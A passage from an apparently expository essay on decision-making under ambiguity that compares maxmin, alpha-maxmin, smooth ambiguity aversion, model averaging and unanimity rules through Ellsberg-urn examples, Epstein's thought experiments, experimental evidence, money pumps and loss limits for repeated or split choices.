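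Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique is about agents who dislike ambiguity and have complete rankings. They explicitly leave out Bewley's incomplete preferences, so their examples aren't aimed at the unanimity rule.

### What the replies concede

Siniscalchi accepts the examples, which he says were already well known, but denies that they have to count against the agent. Choosing not to hear the news, he argues, trades the value of information against the value of commitment. If the agent could bind itself beforehand to bet on black, the news would do it no harm. He then changes the example so that the news is useful. Without it, the agent can hold only "red or yellow" (worth 30) or black alone (worth 0). With it, the agent can bet on yellow when the ball is yellow and on a colour of its choice when it isn't. If the agent could commit, it would use the news to obtain "black or yellow", worth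 60. Without commitment, it foresees that it will end up with "red or yellow", so the news is worth nothing to it.

Siniscalchi defends wanting protection from one's own later choices by comparing the agent to a smoker who throws away the cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected this comparison. They wrote that a smoker can't reason away an addiction, while a way of handling uncertainty is a mental construct that the agent can change. Siniscalchi answers that the preferences are reasonable if the agent still has them after reflection.

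That answer shows that the behaviour is coherent. It is less help to an agent that hasn't yet picked a rule, since such an agent can treat the 30 or the 12.9 as a loss from caution that averaging avoids. Siniscalchi finds the sunk-cost example unconvincing but shares the critics' misgivings about letting past decisions influence later ones. Everyone in the exchange rejects the agent that fails to foresee its own change of mind, because it can end up paying a fee for something it could have had for free.

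The critique and several responses appeared together in a special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* (2009). In one response, *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics that the literature hasn't shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. He suggests that rational choice should aim at robustness rather than at avoiding ambiguity, and argues that robust choice depends on context and may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. A loss limit fits this description well. An agent can want one without disliking ambiguity, so that its acts are tolerable if its weights turn out to be wrong.

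### Weights that rest on soft information

The agent's weights on the models don't deserve as much trust as the odds inside each model. Klibanoff and colleagues' manager, for example, could only guess which expert was best informed. Averaging multiplies the weights by the odds and so loses the distinction between them.

An agent that is unsure of a model's weight can't replace the smooth rule by adjusting that weight and averaging. Suppose the agent suspects that model B deserves more than 0.01 and uses 0.1 instead. This makes it warier only of acts that do badly under B. An act that gains 5 under B and loses 0.3 under A has an average gain of −0.247 when B's weight is 0.01 and +0.23 when it is 0.1, so the adjustment makes the agent accept a bet on B being true. The smooth rule always shifts weight toward the model under which the act being considered does worse.

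Klibanoff and colleagues accept that this argument has a limit. Their agent dislikes variation across models only when it comes from an ambiguous source, as when the weights come from judgement. If someone picks the model by rolling a fair die, the weights are as reliable as any other odds, and the agent should use them to average the models into one.

### Epstein's two urns

If an agent is unsure of its weights on the models and wary of unknown odds, it should presumably be wary of betting on which model is right. But the smooth rule assumes that the agent maximises expected utility when it makes such bets. Epstein built his first thought experiment on this tension.

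One urn contains three balls: one with the label r, and two others that each carry the label b or g, in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball from this label urn to decide how to fill a second urn, the colour urn:

- If the label is r, the colour urn gets one red, one blue and one green ball.
- If the label is b, it gets one red and two blue balls.
- If the label is g, it gets one red and two green balls.

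The agent can bet on the colour drawn from the second urn or on the label drawn from the first. Each urn resembles Ellsberg's, so an agent that dislikes ambiguity should prefer red to blue and "blue or green" to "red or green", and likewise for the labels. If the three ways of filling the colour urn are the models, the smooth rule can't produce this pattern for the labels, because the agent would have to give r more weight than b to prefer r to b, and b more weight than r to prefer "b or g" to "r or g". Yet the agent knows less about the labels than about the colours. The chance of blue must lie between 1/9 and 5/9, while the chance of label b can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Epstein concluded that any difference in how the rule treats the two urns is in the wrong direction.

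He then used the experiment against the claim that μ describes beliefs and φ describes attitudes. Suppose the agent knows that the label urn holds 90 balls and that 30 of them carry the label r. If the agent also learns that at least 20 carry b and at least 20 carry g, a bet on blue intuitively becomes more attractive. But symmetry requires weights of one-third on each label in both cases, so beliefs are the same and only a different φ can explain the change. If φ varies from one situation to the next, nobody can measure it with urns and then use it to study financial markets, as several economists had done.

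Suppose the agent learns that the three labels are equally likely. The chance of blue is then 1/3, the same as for red, and no ambiguity remains. With unchanged weights and a concave φ, the agent still prefers red, so its apparent caution is now a mistake about ordinary probabilities.

### The reply, and what it leaves open

Klibanoff and colleagues answered in 2012 that Epstein had chosen the wrong models, because the agent also knows something about the label urn and a state that records only the colour cannot include that information. In their version, the label urn holds six balls, exactly two of them labelled r. A state records both a label and a colour, and there are five models, one for each way of dividing the other four balls between b and g. The chance of label b is 4/6, 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 or 0, and the corresponding chance of blue is 5/9, 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 or 1/9.

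With equal weights on the models that remain possible, a win worth 90 and θ = 0.05, the values come out as follows:

| What the agent knows about the other four balls | Bet on red, or on r | Bet on blue | Bet on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| At least one b and one g | 30 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Two b and two g | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The agent now shows Ellsberg's pattern for both urns, and more strongly for the labels. Extra information raises the value of blue while φ stays the same, and the difference between red and blue disappears when the agent knows the whole composition. All of Epstein's intuitions about the first experiment hold.

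Epstein had foreseen this move and objected that if modellers may always enlarge the set of states, no observation could refute the assumption about bets on models. Klibanoff and colleagues replied that experimenters can test the assumption whenever both urns physically exist. They also said that the choice of states follows a rule fixed in advance, which requires the states to cover all the information the agent has.

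The agent values a bet on a model less than a lottery whose known chance equals the model's weight. At θ = 0.05, a bet on a model with a weight of 1/5 is worth 4.4 to it, while a lottery with a known chance of 1/5 is worth 18. But its choices among bets on models still follow a single set of weights. Suppose the agent knows that the even composition, two b and two g, has a chance of exactly 1/3, and knows nothing about the chances of the other four compositions. It might well show Ellsberg's pattern again when betting on compositions. Accommodating this would take another layer of models, and the top layer would always have definite weights. The reply removes the paradox but doesn't explain why the agent's doubts should stop at any particular layer.

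A loss limit protects only against the possibilities that the agent counts as models, so the choice of layer also changes how much protection the agent gets. Suppose an act gains 1 unless the label is b, in which case it loses *L*. At θ = 1 and with equal weights, an agent that treats the three labels as models accepts losses of up to 0.82. An agent that treats the five compositions as models accepts up to 1.50, because label b is now an ordinary chance event inside each model. Averaging would allow losses of up to 2.

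### Spreading a bet over two urns

Epstein's second experiment does not require bets on models. Two urns, filled by people who have never been in contact, each hold 50 balls that are red or blue in unknown proportions. The agent can bet on red from the first urn, bet on red from the second, or toss a fair coin to choose between the two bets.

Epstein thought an ambiguity-averse agent would be indifferent among all three, because neither bet hedges the other. The agent is indifferent under maxmin and alpha-maxmin, but it prefers the coin toss under the smooth rule. For example, suppose each urn is all red or all blue, with equal weights and independently of the other. Either bet alone has an expected utility of 0 or 90. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0 or 90 with weight one-quarter each, and 45 with weight one-half. At θ = 0.05, a single bet is worth 13.6 and the coin toss 23.7.

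Klibanoff and colleagues defend this preference as ordinary diversification. They have the better case on this point, at least for an agent that cares about loss limits. The coin toss makes the agent less likely to face the worst expected utility, and a rule that depends only on the extremes isn't affected by that improvement. They also cite an experiment by Robin Cubitt, Gijs van de Kuilen and Mukerji, which circulated in 2011 and appeared in a journal in 2020. It found evidence that people averse to ambiguity tend to prefer the mixture. Mukerji is also one of the inventors of the smooth rule.

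### When choices reveal the weights

Epstein's objection that choices among ordinary acts don't pin down μ and φ still holds in many settings. An outsider who can't separate the agent's weights from its caution can't work out a limit such as ln(1/*w*)/θ. Denti and Pomatto prove that ordinary choices reveal all the parameters uniquely when the agent believes data could identify the true model.

Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, explains what this means when there are finitely many states. Each model must correspond to one cell of a partition of the states, so that anyone who learned the full state would know which model was right. Ellsberg's urn fails the condition if a state records only the colour drawn, since a red ball can come from any composition, but meets it if the state also records a count of the balls afterwards. The five models in the 2012 reply fail it because all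 five give the same chance, 2/18, to drawing label r and then a red ball.

Ozbek shows how an observer could find the cells by offering small transfers of utility between states. Suppose an act is worth 30 in every state, and two equally weighted models each contain a fair coin toss. Adding 3 on heads and subtracting 3 on tails within one model leaves every model's expected utility unchanged, so the agent is indifferent. Adding 3 throughout one model and subtracting 3 throughout the other lowers the act's value by about 0.22 for an agent with θ = 0.05, whichever model gains. Once the observer knows the cells, larger trade-offs between cells reveal the weights and the shape of φ.

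The method fails for an averaging agent because the agent is indifferent to both kinds of transfer. Its choices depend only on the weight of a model multiplied by the probability of a state within it. This can count in favour of averaging, because the agent never has to decide which uncertainty to put in the probabilities within models and which to put in the weights on the models. That decision changed the loss limit from 0.82 to 1.50.

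### Why should the best case count?

Alpha-maxmin puts no weights on the models, so the objection that a rule ignores its own weights doesn't apply. An agent that worries about being wrong has an obvious reason to consider the worst case, but it's harder to see why it should give an act any credit for the best case, which is just the prediction of the model most favorable to that act.

One defence is that the credit for the best case may only reflect how the rule is written. In Ellsberg's urn, an agent with α = 3/4 makes the same choices as a maxmin agent with a narrower range of models, so we can describe the agent as cautious, having discarded the most extreme models, rather than as optimistic. But this second description isn't always available, and without it the best-case term raises an act's value because a single model makes a favourable prediction.

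The other, practical defence of the best case is that some term besides the worst case has to count, or one model can rule out any action. But the average can serve as that term, as in Hodges and Lehmann's rule, and it takes every model into account. An agent that has weights therefore has little reason to use the best case. Without weights, the best case is a reasonable substitute when there are only two models, because it is then the other model's prediction. With more models, the best case is more likely to come from one the agent hardly believes.

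### How people choose

In a 2007 experiment, summarised in *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), Yoram Halevy asked subjects to price bets on four urns. One had known odds, one had unknown odds, and two were two-stage lotteries, in which chance first set the odds and then the outcome. An averaging agent gives the same price to any two bets with the same overall chance of winning. Other theories predict different orderings of the four prices, so Halevy could sort subjects by the theory that fitted them best. Each theory fitted some subjects, but none fitted all of them. Epstein cites the experiment as some support for his suspicion that people who are averse to ambiguity also tend to make mistakes about two-stage lotteries. A 2015 study by Mohammed Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido found only a weak association between the two.

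Dembo and colleagues had more data on each person. They reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 subjects each made 50 choices. In each round, a subject divided a budget among three assets, whose prices changed between rounds. Each asset paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. They assumed nothing about the shape of the utility function and scored how well each subject's choices fit each theory. A score of 0.9 means that the choices fit the theory once every budget shrinks by 10%.

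| Theory | Share of subjects who score above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, all states equally likely | 28.6% |
| Alpha-maxmin | 39.6% |
| Equal probabilities without expected utility | 44.8% |
| The better of the previous two for each subject | 50.0% |
| Any rule that treats the two uncertain states alike and respects the known odds | 68.2% |

Alpha-maxmin fits 42.9% of the subjects better than the theory in the third row does, and that theory is the better fit for 44.8%. The best-fitting α clusters just above 1/2, so these subjects were mildly cautious on average and far from maxmin. At exactly 1/2, the rule gives both uncertain states a probability of 1/3, as an averaging agent would. At 0.55, for illustration, the agent treats the worse state as having a probability of about 0.37, and when the alternative is a sure status quo, it accepts a possible loss of at most 0.82 times the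 best gain.

The smooth rule is missing from the comparison because its predictions depend jointly on u, φ and μ, which nobody observes. Other experiments provide indirect evidence about it. According to Ozbek, a 2019 study by Aurélien Baillon and Placido found that people tend to become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off, which counts against the exponential form as a description of behavior. Chen and Schonger, in *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes*, tested a pair of acts proposed by Mark Machina. Four leading theories of ambiguity, including maxmin and the smooth rule, predict indifference between the two acts. In three experiments, subjects instead preferred the act whose ambiguity concerned the low outcomes. This result doesn't favor averaging either, since the independence axiom alone implies the same indifference.

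Evidence of this kind can rule out a theory as a description of everybody. It can also show that a pattern such as spreading bets over separate urns appeals to people who haven't read the theory, but not that the pattern is wise. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices because outside the laboratory the person offering a bet may well have rigged it. Distrust is sensible outside the laboratory but a mistake with an honest urn. An experiment that explained to subjects the sure-thing principle and the case against it, then let them choose again, would be better evidence of which rule survives reflection than any count of first choices.

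The experiments also include few of the choices on which the rules differ most. In the portfolio experiment, subjects could not lose more than the round's budget on any asset, and the two uncertain states were symmetric. We cannot infer from an α estimated on such choices whether an agent should accept a loss of 13 or of 999,999 under a model with a weight of one in a million.

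## Does the protection hold when the status quo is uncertain or choices are repeated?

The loss limits for alpha-maxmin and the smooth rule assume that the status quo is worth the same under every model and that the agent chooses only once. Many decisions meet neither condition. For example, a company deciding whether to replace a supplier doesn't know how the current one would perform, and it will probably face another proposal next month.

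### When doing nothing is also a gamble

Suppose the status quo is worth 10 under model A and 0 under model B, and a proposal is worth 1 under both. A maxmin agent compares the worst cases, 1 and 0, and accepts. If A is right, it has lost 9. The other rules, with equal weights on the models where they need weights, give these values:

| Rule | Status quo | Proposal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0 | 1 | accept |
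| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | accept |
| Exponential, θ = 1 | 0.69 | 1 | accept |
| Averaging | 5 | 1 | refuse |
| Unanimity | no single value | no single value | refuse |

An alpha-maxmin agent accepts whenever α is at least 0.9. With a sure status quo, an agent with α = 0.9 would risk at most 0.11 for a gain of 1, but here it risks 9. The exponential agent accepts if A's weight is at most 63%. At that weight the proposal loses 5.3 on average, so acceptance no longer guarantees even a non-negative average gain.

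The exponential rule shows where the protection goes. Write *s*(*m*) for the value of the status quo under model *m* and *g*(*m*) for the act's gain. The agent accepts when

Σ*ₘ* μ(*m*) · exp(−θ(*s*(*m*) + *g*(*m*))) ≤ Σ*ₘ* μ(*m*) · exp(−θ · *s*(*m*)).

Dividing by the right-hand side gives the earlier test on gains, but with weights proportional to μ(*m*) · exp(−θ · *s*(*m*)) instead of μ(*m*). The agent therefore gives little weight to models under which the status quo is good. In the example, A's weight falls from one-half to about 0.000045, and the loss limit under A rises from 0.69 to 10.

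The unanimity rule and averaging avoid the problem because they satisfy the independence axiom, so subtracting the status quo from both sides of a comparison changes nothing. Alpha-maxmin satisfies that axiom only for mixtures with sure outcomes, so the status quo can be subtracted if it is the same under every model, but not if it varies.

Comparing the acts separately can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose the status quo is worth anything from 0 to 10, depending on the model, and a proposal adds 1 in every case. If the agent accepts the proposal only when its worst case, 1, beats the agent's best estimate of the status quo, say 5, it rejects an act that gains under every model. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) gives a similar example from sequential decision-making, in which the baseline policy takes a poor action in a state with known consequences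 and the best action in a state with uncertain ones. A plain worst-case method doesn't count even the optimal policy as safe, because it doesn't account for the same uncertainty affecting both policies. Comparing them under the same model avoids this, and can improve on the plain method by an arbitrarily large margin.

### Applying the rules to gains

The remedy is to subtract the status quo's value under each model, then apply the rule to the gains. The earlier derivations then hold for any status quo, because "doing nothing" has a gain of 0 under every model. The alpha-maxmin limit is again (1 − α)/α times the largest gain, and the exponential limit is again ln(1/*w*)/θ for a model of weight *w*. In the example, the gains are −9 under A and +1 under B, and all the rules in the table reject the change.

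Maxmin on gains is the unanimity rule with inertia, because the smallest gain is non-negative exactly when all the gains are. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) applies it to choosing treatments when the data give only a range of possible average effects for each group of people. The best policy by this criterion keeps the baseline treatment for every group whose range contains zero.

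Applying a rule to gains makes the agent's choices depend on where it starts, as they do under unanimity. It can also make the agent reluctant to buy insurance. Suppose the status quo is worth 0 under A, which has weight 0.99, and −100 under B. An insurance policy costs *p* under A and removes the whole loss under B. The most each agent would pay is:

| Rule | Largest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|
| Unanimity (maxmin on gains) | 0 |
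| Exponential on gains, θ = 1 | 0.01 |
| Half average, half worst case, on gains | 0.50 |
| Averaging | 1.01 |
| Alpha-maxmin on gains, α = 0.9 | 11.1 |
| Exponential on outcomes, θ = 1 | 95.4 |

An exponential agent that judges gains treats the premium as a nearly certain loss and the payout as an improbable gain, so it pays about a hundredth of what an averaging agent would. The same agent judging outcomes will pay almost any premium to avoid the loss under B.

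Whether the agent should judge outcomes or gains depends on what they want protection from. Someone managing their own affairs has good reason to judge outcomes, since they care about where they end up. A regulator or trustee acting for other people has more reason to judge gains, because those people can fairly complain about a change that left them worse off. Judging gains is the only way to keep a loss limit relative to the status quo, so the rest of this section assumes that the agent judges gains.

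### Three accepted steps that lose under every model

Judging gains has a further drawback for alpha-maxmin. An agent that values outcomes gives each position a single number and moves only when the number doesn't fall, so no series of moves can leave it worse off than when it started. An agent that judges gains lacks this safeguard because it evaluates each change from a new starting point.

Take three models and α = 0.6. A proposal loses 1 under the first two models and gains 1.9 under the third, so its value is

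0.6 · (−1) + 0.4 · 1.9 = 0.16,

and the agent accepts. Then it receives the same offer with the models rotated, and then the other rotation:

| Step | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Value at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | −1 | −1 | +1.9 | 0.16 |
| second | −1 | +1.9 | −1 | 0.16 |
| third | +1.9 | −1 | −1 | 0.16 |
| total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The agent accepts every step and loses 0.1 per round whichever model is right, so after a hundred rounds it has lost 10. Bewley's inertia prevents this kind of money pump.

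The problem comes from the best-case term. The agent counts a best case of 1.9 at each step, for a total of 5.7, but the three best cases come from three different models and can't all happen together.

A higher α makes the cycle harder to build. Suppose there are *n* models, and each step loses 1 under all but one of them and gains *G* under the last, with a different model gaining each time. The agent accepts each step if *G* is at least α/(1 − α), and the *n* steps add up to *G* − (*n* − 1) under every model. A sure loss is therefore possible whenever α is below 1 − 1/*n*. At or above that level, the agent rejects any step that loses on an equally weighted average of the models, so the total can't be negative under all of them. The threshold is 1/2 for two models, 2/3 for three and 0.99 for a hundred, so an agent with many models can avoid the cycle only if α is so high that the rule is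 almost maxmin. Only models that aren't blends of others count towards *n*, so Ellsberg's urn has two, despite its 61 possible compositions.

The exponential rule with fixed weights can't produce such a cycle, because it never accepts an act with a negative average gain. To prove this, note that exp(−*x*) is never below 1 − *x*, so an accepted step satisfies

1 − θ · Σ*ₘ* μ(*m*) · *g*(*m*) ≤ Σ*ₘ* μ(*m*) · exp(−θ · *g*(*m*)) ≤ 1,

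and so Σ*ₘ* μ(*m*) · *g*(*m*) ≥ 0. Averages add, so the average gain of any number of accepted steps is also non-negative, and a total that is negative under every model is impossible. With equal weights, each step in the table has an average gain of −0.033, and the exponential agent refuses it at any θ. The same holds for any concave φ applied to gains.

The proof assumes that the weights stay fixed, but a learning agent's weights change. It also guarantees little about any one model, because the total can have a positive average across models and still be a very large loss under B, as it can for an averaging agent.

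### Small stakes and kinks

The smooth rule also protects the agent less when each act is small, as the bet on black showed. Take that bet again, with equal weights on 0, 30 and 60 black balls. The agent can buy the bet or sell it to someone else, in whole or in part. The table gives the range of prices, per full bet, at which it does neither:

| Size of the bet | Maxmin | Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.75 | Exponential, θ = 0.05 |
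|---|---|---|---|
| full | 0 to 60 | 15 to 45 | 17.1 to 42.9 |
| one-tenth | 0 to 60 | 15 to 45 | 28.5 to 31.5 |
| one-hundredth | 0 to 60 | 15 to 45 | 29.85 to 30.15 |

The range doesn't depend on the bet's size for the first two agents because the bet's value, as a function of its size, has a kink at the sure status quo. A buyer worries that the urn has no black balls, and a seller worries that it has 60. For alpha-maxmin, the slopes on the two sides of the kink differ by 2α − 1 times the gap between the best and the worst model. The kink disappears at α = 1/2, and below that the agent will take either side of the same bet.

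The exponential agent's range shrinks in proportion to the stake. *Does Uncertainty Vanish in the Small?* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino, 2011) examines a bet that wins or loses an amount *t* with unknown probability. The penalties for disagreement between the models and for chance within them are both proportional to *t*², so caution about ambiguity doesn't shrink faster than ordinary risk aversion. The exception is an agent whose weights settle on a single model as the stakes shrink. For that agent, the penalty for disagreement shrinks faster than *t*².

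Economists call aversion first-order if it comes from a kink and second-order if it fades at small stakes. Lang (2017) shows that staying out of an ambiguous venture entirely can be the best choice under first-order ambiguity aversion, whereas an agent with second-order ambiguity aversion takes some exposure exactly when the venture has a positive expected outcome under some subjective belief the agent holds.

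A small change to the portfolio example of Klibanoff and colleagues illustrates this. Their ambiguous asset has an expected payoff of $1.25 under one model and $1.75 under the other. If the safe asset paid $1.30, a maxmin investor would hold none of the ambiguous asset. An exponential investor with equal weights on the two models would hold a little of it at every θ, because its average payoff is $1.50.

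In the portfolio experiment that Dembo and colleagues reanalysed, subjects can avoid exposure to ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two uncertain assets. This position is optimal for a range of prices under the kinked specification, but only for a negligible set of prices under the smooth one. In their version of alpha-maxmin, a risk-averse subject with α = 0.55 would hold equal amounts whenever the price ratio is between 0.82 and 1.22.

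Klibanoff and colleagues point out that their formula also permits a φ with a kink. Suppose φ(*x*) is *x* for gains and 10*x* for losses. In the two-model example with weight 0.01 on B, the agent then accepts a loss under B of up to 9.9 times the gain under A, at every scale. This restores caution about small acts, but the limit is only ten times stricter than averaging's, and like averaging's it rises as the promised gain grows or B's weight shrinks.

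### Splitting one act into many

An agent that is almost neutral about small acts is easy to lead into a large one. In the two-model example with θ = 1, consider a proposal that gains 1 under A and loses 50 under B. As a single act it is far beyond the largest acceptable loss of 4.15. Now divide it into 100 equal steps that each gain 0.01 and lose 0.5. For one step,

0.99 · exp(−0.01) + 0.01 · exp(0.5) = 0.9966,

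which is below 1. The agent accepts this step, and then the next 99 for the same reason, and ends up with the act it would have refused. Forty-two equal steps would have been enough.

Judging *n* equal steps separately is the same as judging the whole act with θ/*n* in place of θ, because each step's gains are one *n*th of the total. The table gives the largest total loss under B that the agent accepts for a total gain of 1 under A:

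| Number of equal steps | Largest acceptable total loss at θ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.15 |
| 10 | 23.4 |
| 100 | 68.6 |
| 1,000 | 94.4 |
| Averaging | 99 |

The rule fails here because it treats the disagreement between models as independent from step to step. If B is right, it is right in all 100 steps, and the losses add up. The variance of the whole act's gain across the models is 25.7, but the variances of the steps add up to only 0.257, so the agent counts a hundredth of the disagreement it faces. Within a model, if each step has its own independent coin toss, the variances do add up, and an agent can judge the steps one at a time without understating the risk.

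Economists met this problem when they divided time into ever shorter periods. *Smooth Ambiguity Aversion toward Small Risks and Continuous-Time Recursive Utility* (Skiadas, 2013) showed that the smooth rule gives approximately the same values as expected utility for small risks of the kind used in continuous-time finance. Maccheroni and colleagues attribute that result, at least in a static setting like theirs, to weights that concentrate on a single model.

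Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, explain the disappearance through the imagined opponent, who incurs a penalty for changing the agent's weights on the models. As periods get shorter, the models' predictions for any one period differ less, but the penalty for shifting weight between models stays the same. In a short enough period, the opponent gains almost nothing by changing the weights and leaves them alone.

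One proposal is to raise θ in inverse proportion to the length of the periods. In the example, θ = 1 for the whole act becomes θ = 100 for each of the 100 steps, and the agent refuses each step exactly when it would refuse the whole. Even if the steps are unequal, each accepted step can lose at most ln(1/*w*)/(100θ) under a model of weight *w*, so a hundred of them can lose at most ln(1/*w*)/θ in total.

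θ then goes to infinity as the periods shrink, but Hansen and Miao consider it misguided to object to this. They compare θ to a discount factor. An agent that discounts by 5% a year has a daily discount factor very close to 1 but still discounts the future. Hansen and Miao admit that no conversion between period lengths is perfect. Suzuki (2018), in *Continuous-time smooth ambiguity preferences*, instead changes the model, exchanging the roles of the weights and the function φ so that the agent remains cautious in the limit.

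Scaling θ works well when the agent knows how many steps to expect, as an economist does when choosing the length of a period. If an agent expects 100 proposals and receives 1,000, its cap on the loss from each proposal is ten times too high. If it receives only one, it refuses any loss above 0.046 under B, although it could safely accept a loss of up to 4.61.

Some rules need no such adjustment. The worst case of a sum is never below the sum of the worst cases, so a maxmin agent that accepts each of several steps would also accept them all as one act. The same is true of the half-average, half-worst-case rule and of the average over the worst 5% of models, since both amount to maxmin over a set of blended models. For these rules, the one-shot limit applies to the steps combined, with the total gains in place of the single act's gains. Alpha-maxmin at α = 0.9 also refuses the 100 small steps,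 because shrinking an act doesn't change the sign of its value, but it can still accept a series of rotated steps whose total it would refuse.

These rules can be safe against splitting only because the losses they allow grow with the gains. If a rule has no memory and accepts an act that loses 0.1 under B, an agent offered that act 1,000 times will accept it every time and lose 100 under B. No rule that judges each act in isolation can cap the total loss at a fixed amount unless it rejects every act that loses under any model.

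### Keeping a running total

An agent that wants a fixed ceiling has to remember what it has already accepted. For each model *m* it can keep a total *T*(*m*) of the gains, under that model, of all the acts it has taken so far. It accepts a new act with gains *g* only if

Σ*ₘ* μ(*m*) · exp(−θ(*T*(*m*) + *g*(*m*))) ≤ 1.

This is the exponential test applied to the totals, so the argument for the one-shot case gives the same limit here. The agent's cumulative loss under a model of weight *w* never exceeds ln(1/*w*)/θ, however many acts it accepts and however small they are.

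In the example, the sum after one step is 0.9966 and after two steps 0.9976. A third would bring it to

0.99 · exp(−0.03) + 0.01 · exp(1.5) = 1.0056,

so the agent stops after two steps, with a total expected loss of 1 under B. Running totals also stop the three-step cycle. After the first step, an alpha-maxmin agent with α = 0.6 has totals of −1, −1 and +1.9. The second step would change them to −2, +0.9 and +0.9, which have a value of −0.84, and the agent refuses.

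The test on totals is too lenient on its own, because past gains can offset a new act's losses. Suppose the exponential agent's acts so far have gained 1,000 under both models. A new act that gains nothing under A and loses 1,000 under B would then pass. The agent should therefore also apply the rule to each new act by itself, and accept the act only if it passes both tests. Every accepted act then has a non-negative average gain, as before.

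A single test that requires each act to raise the value of the totals also keeps the cumulative loss under the ceiling, but it makes a successful agent almost unable to take risks. If the totals are 10 under A and 0 under B, further gains under A are worth almost nothing to an exponential agent, and B's effective weight rises from 1% to 99.5%. The agent can then accept a proposal that gains another 1 under A only if it loses less than 0.003 under B. With the two separate tests, the same agent can still accept a loss of 4.15.

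After that loss, though, only 0.46 of the agent's allowance under B remains. Once the allowance is gone, the agent must reject every further act that does harm under B until some other act gains under B. Any fixed ceiling eventually has this effect if the agent keeps accepting acts that lose under the same model. The agent could start a new account each year, but the ceiling would then apply to each year separately, allowing a loss of 46 over ten years.

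To keep the running total, the agent needs memory and also an estimate of what would have happened under each model if it had never acted. That estimate becomes harder to make as the original status quo recedes into the past. A company that reorganised itself five years ago can't easily say what it would be worth today without the change. Setting the baseline to the present position avoids this problem but starts a new running total.

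The agent also has to decide which acts belong to the same account. Suppose each of a company's ten departments keeps its own total, with θ = 1 and a weight of 0.01 on B. The company can then lose 46 under B while every department stays within its limit of 4.61. Anyone who wants the company to take a risky act can divide it among the departments, just as they could have divided it over time.

If the agent adds a model later, that model's total needs to include past acts too. Suppose the agent has accepted 100 acts that each lose 1 under a model C it hadn't thought of, and now gives C a weight of 0.01. If C's total starts at zero, the agent can lose another 4.61 under C. If the total starts at its correct value of −100, the sum is far above 1, and the test rejects every act, including those that help under every model. The agent then needs an exception for acts that bring the sum down.

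Finally, judging each act as it arrives can make the agent miss good combinations. At θ = 1, with a weight of 0.01 on B, the agent refuses an act that gains 1 under A and loses 5 under B. It also refuses an insurance policy that costs 0.05 under A and pays 5 under B. Together they gain 0.95 under A and lose nothing under B, so the agent would accept both if it considered them as a package.

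## What happens when a learning agent uses these rules?

An agent that makes many choices also gathers evidence between them. Under model averaging, the agent sticks to its plans as evidence arrives, but under alpha-maxmin and the smooth rule it may want to abandon them. Under those two rules, it also has to decide how the evidence should change its set of models, or the weights on them, and the loss limits depend on that decision.

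### Plans that reverse

In Ellsberg's urn, where a win is worth 90, the maxmin agent that wanted to avoid free news planned to hold "black or yellow" but would switch to red on hearing that the ball wasn't yellow. An alpha-maxmin agent with α above 1/2 makes the same switch. If it updates each model separately by Bayes' rule, the news makes the bet on red worth 90 − 60α and the bet on black worth 60 − 60α. Red is worth 30 more for any α, so the agent switches.

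Changing the updating rule only moves the conflict to the other choice. Suppose the agent keeps just the model that made the news most likely, the urn with 60 black balls. It then values black at 60 and red at 30, so it takes black. This follows its plan for the choice where yellow pays, but goes against its plan to take red where yellow pays nothing. Once the agent knows the ball is not yellow, the two choices are identical, so any preference between red and black must go against one of these plans.

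*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) gives a condition under which a maxmin agent never reverses a plan. The set of models must be *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of one model's probabilities for the first piece of news with another model's probabilities for what follows. The worst case for a whole plan is then the worst first-stage probabilities combined with the worst case at each later stage, so the agent gets the same answer whether it plans ahead or works backwards.

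In the urn, a rectangular set combines any chance of yellow from 0 to 2/3 with any chance, from 1/3 to 1, that a ball known not to be yellow is red. One combination implies 10 red balls and another implies 90, although the agent knows there are 30.

| Bet on | Expected utility, original set | Expected utility, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| red | 30 | 10 to 90 |
| black | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 30 to 90 |
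| black or yellow | 60 | 0 to 80 |

The maxmin agent now prefers "red or yellow" from the start and keeps that preference. To do so, it has to ignore a fact about the urn, and it no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. The set also depends on the order in which the agent receives information, so it would need a different set if it were going to learn first whether the ball was black.

With alpha-maxmin, an agent may abandon its plan even if its set of probabilities is rectangular. Suppose an event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and the agent receives 100 if it doesn't happen. If it does happen, the agent receives its choice of a sure 10 or an uncertain act worth between 0 and 30. Every combination of these probabilities and values is possible. Let α, the weight on the worst case, be 0.6. After the event, the uncertain act is worth 0.4 · 30 = 12, so the agent prefers it to the sure 10.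 Beforehand, the plan with the sure 10 is worth between 28 and 82, which alpha-maxmin values at 49.6. The plan with the uncertain act is worth between 20 and 86, which it values at 46.4. The agent therefore plans to take the sure 10 and later changes its mind. This happens because each plan's worst case occurs when the event is likely and its best case when the event is unlikely, so the uncertain act's bad outcome counts for more relative to its good outcome in advance than it does afterwards.

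An agent can avoid reversals under any of the rules by applying the rule at each stage to the values it has calculated for the next stage. Klibanoff and colleagues gave the smooth rule this recursive form in 2009. In the urn, the exponential agent with θ = 0.05, which would have paid to stay uninformed, values red at 38.1 and black at 29.7 once it knows that the ball isn't yellow. Putting these values into the first stage gives 50.7 for "red or yellow" and 43.5 for "black or yellow", so the agent's first choice agrees with its later one. But "black or yellow" has an expected utility of exactly 60 under every model. The recursive agent undervalues it because it applies caution separately at each stage, without accounting for the fact that the two uncertainties cancel.

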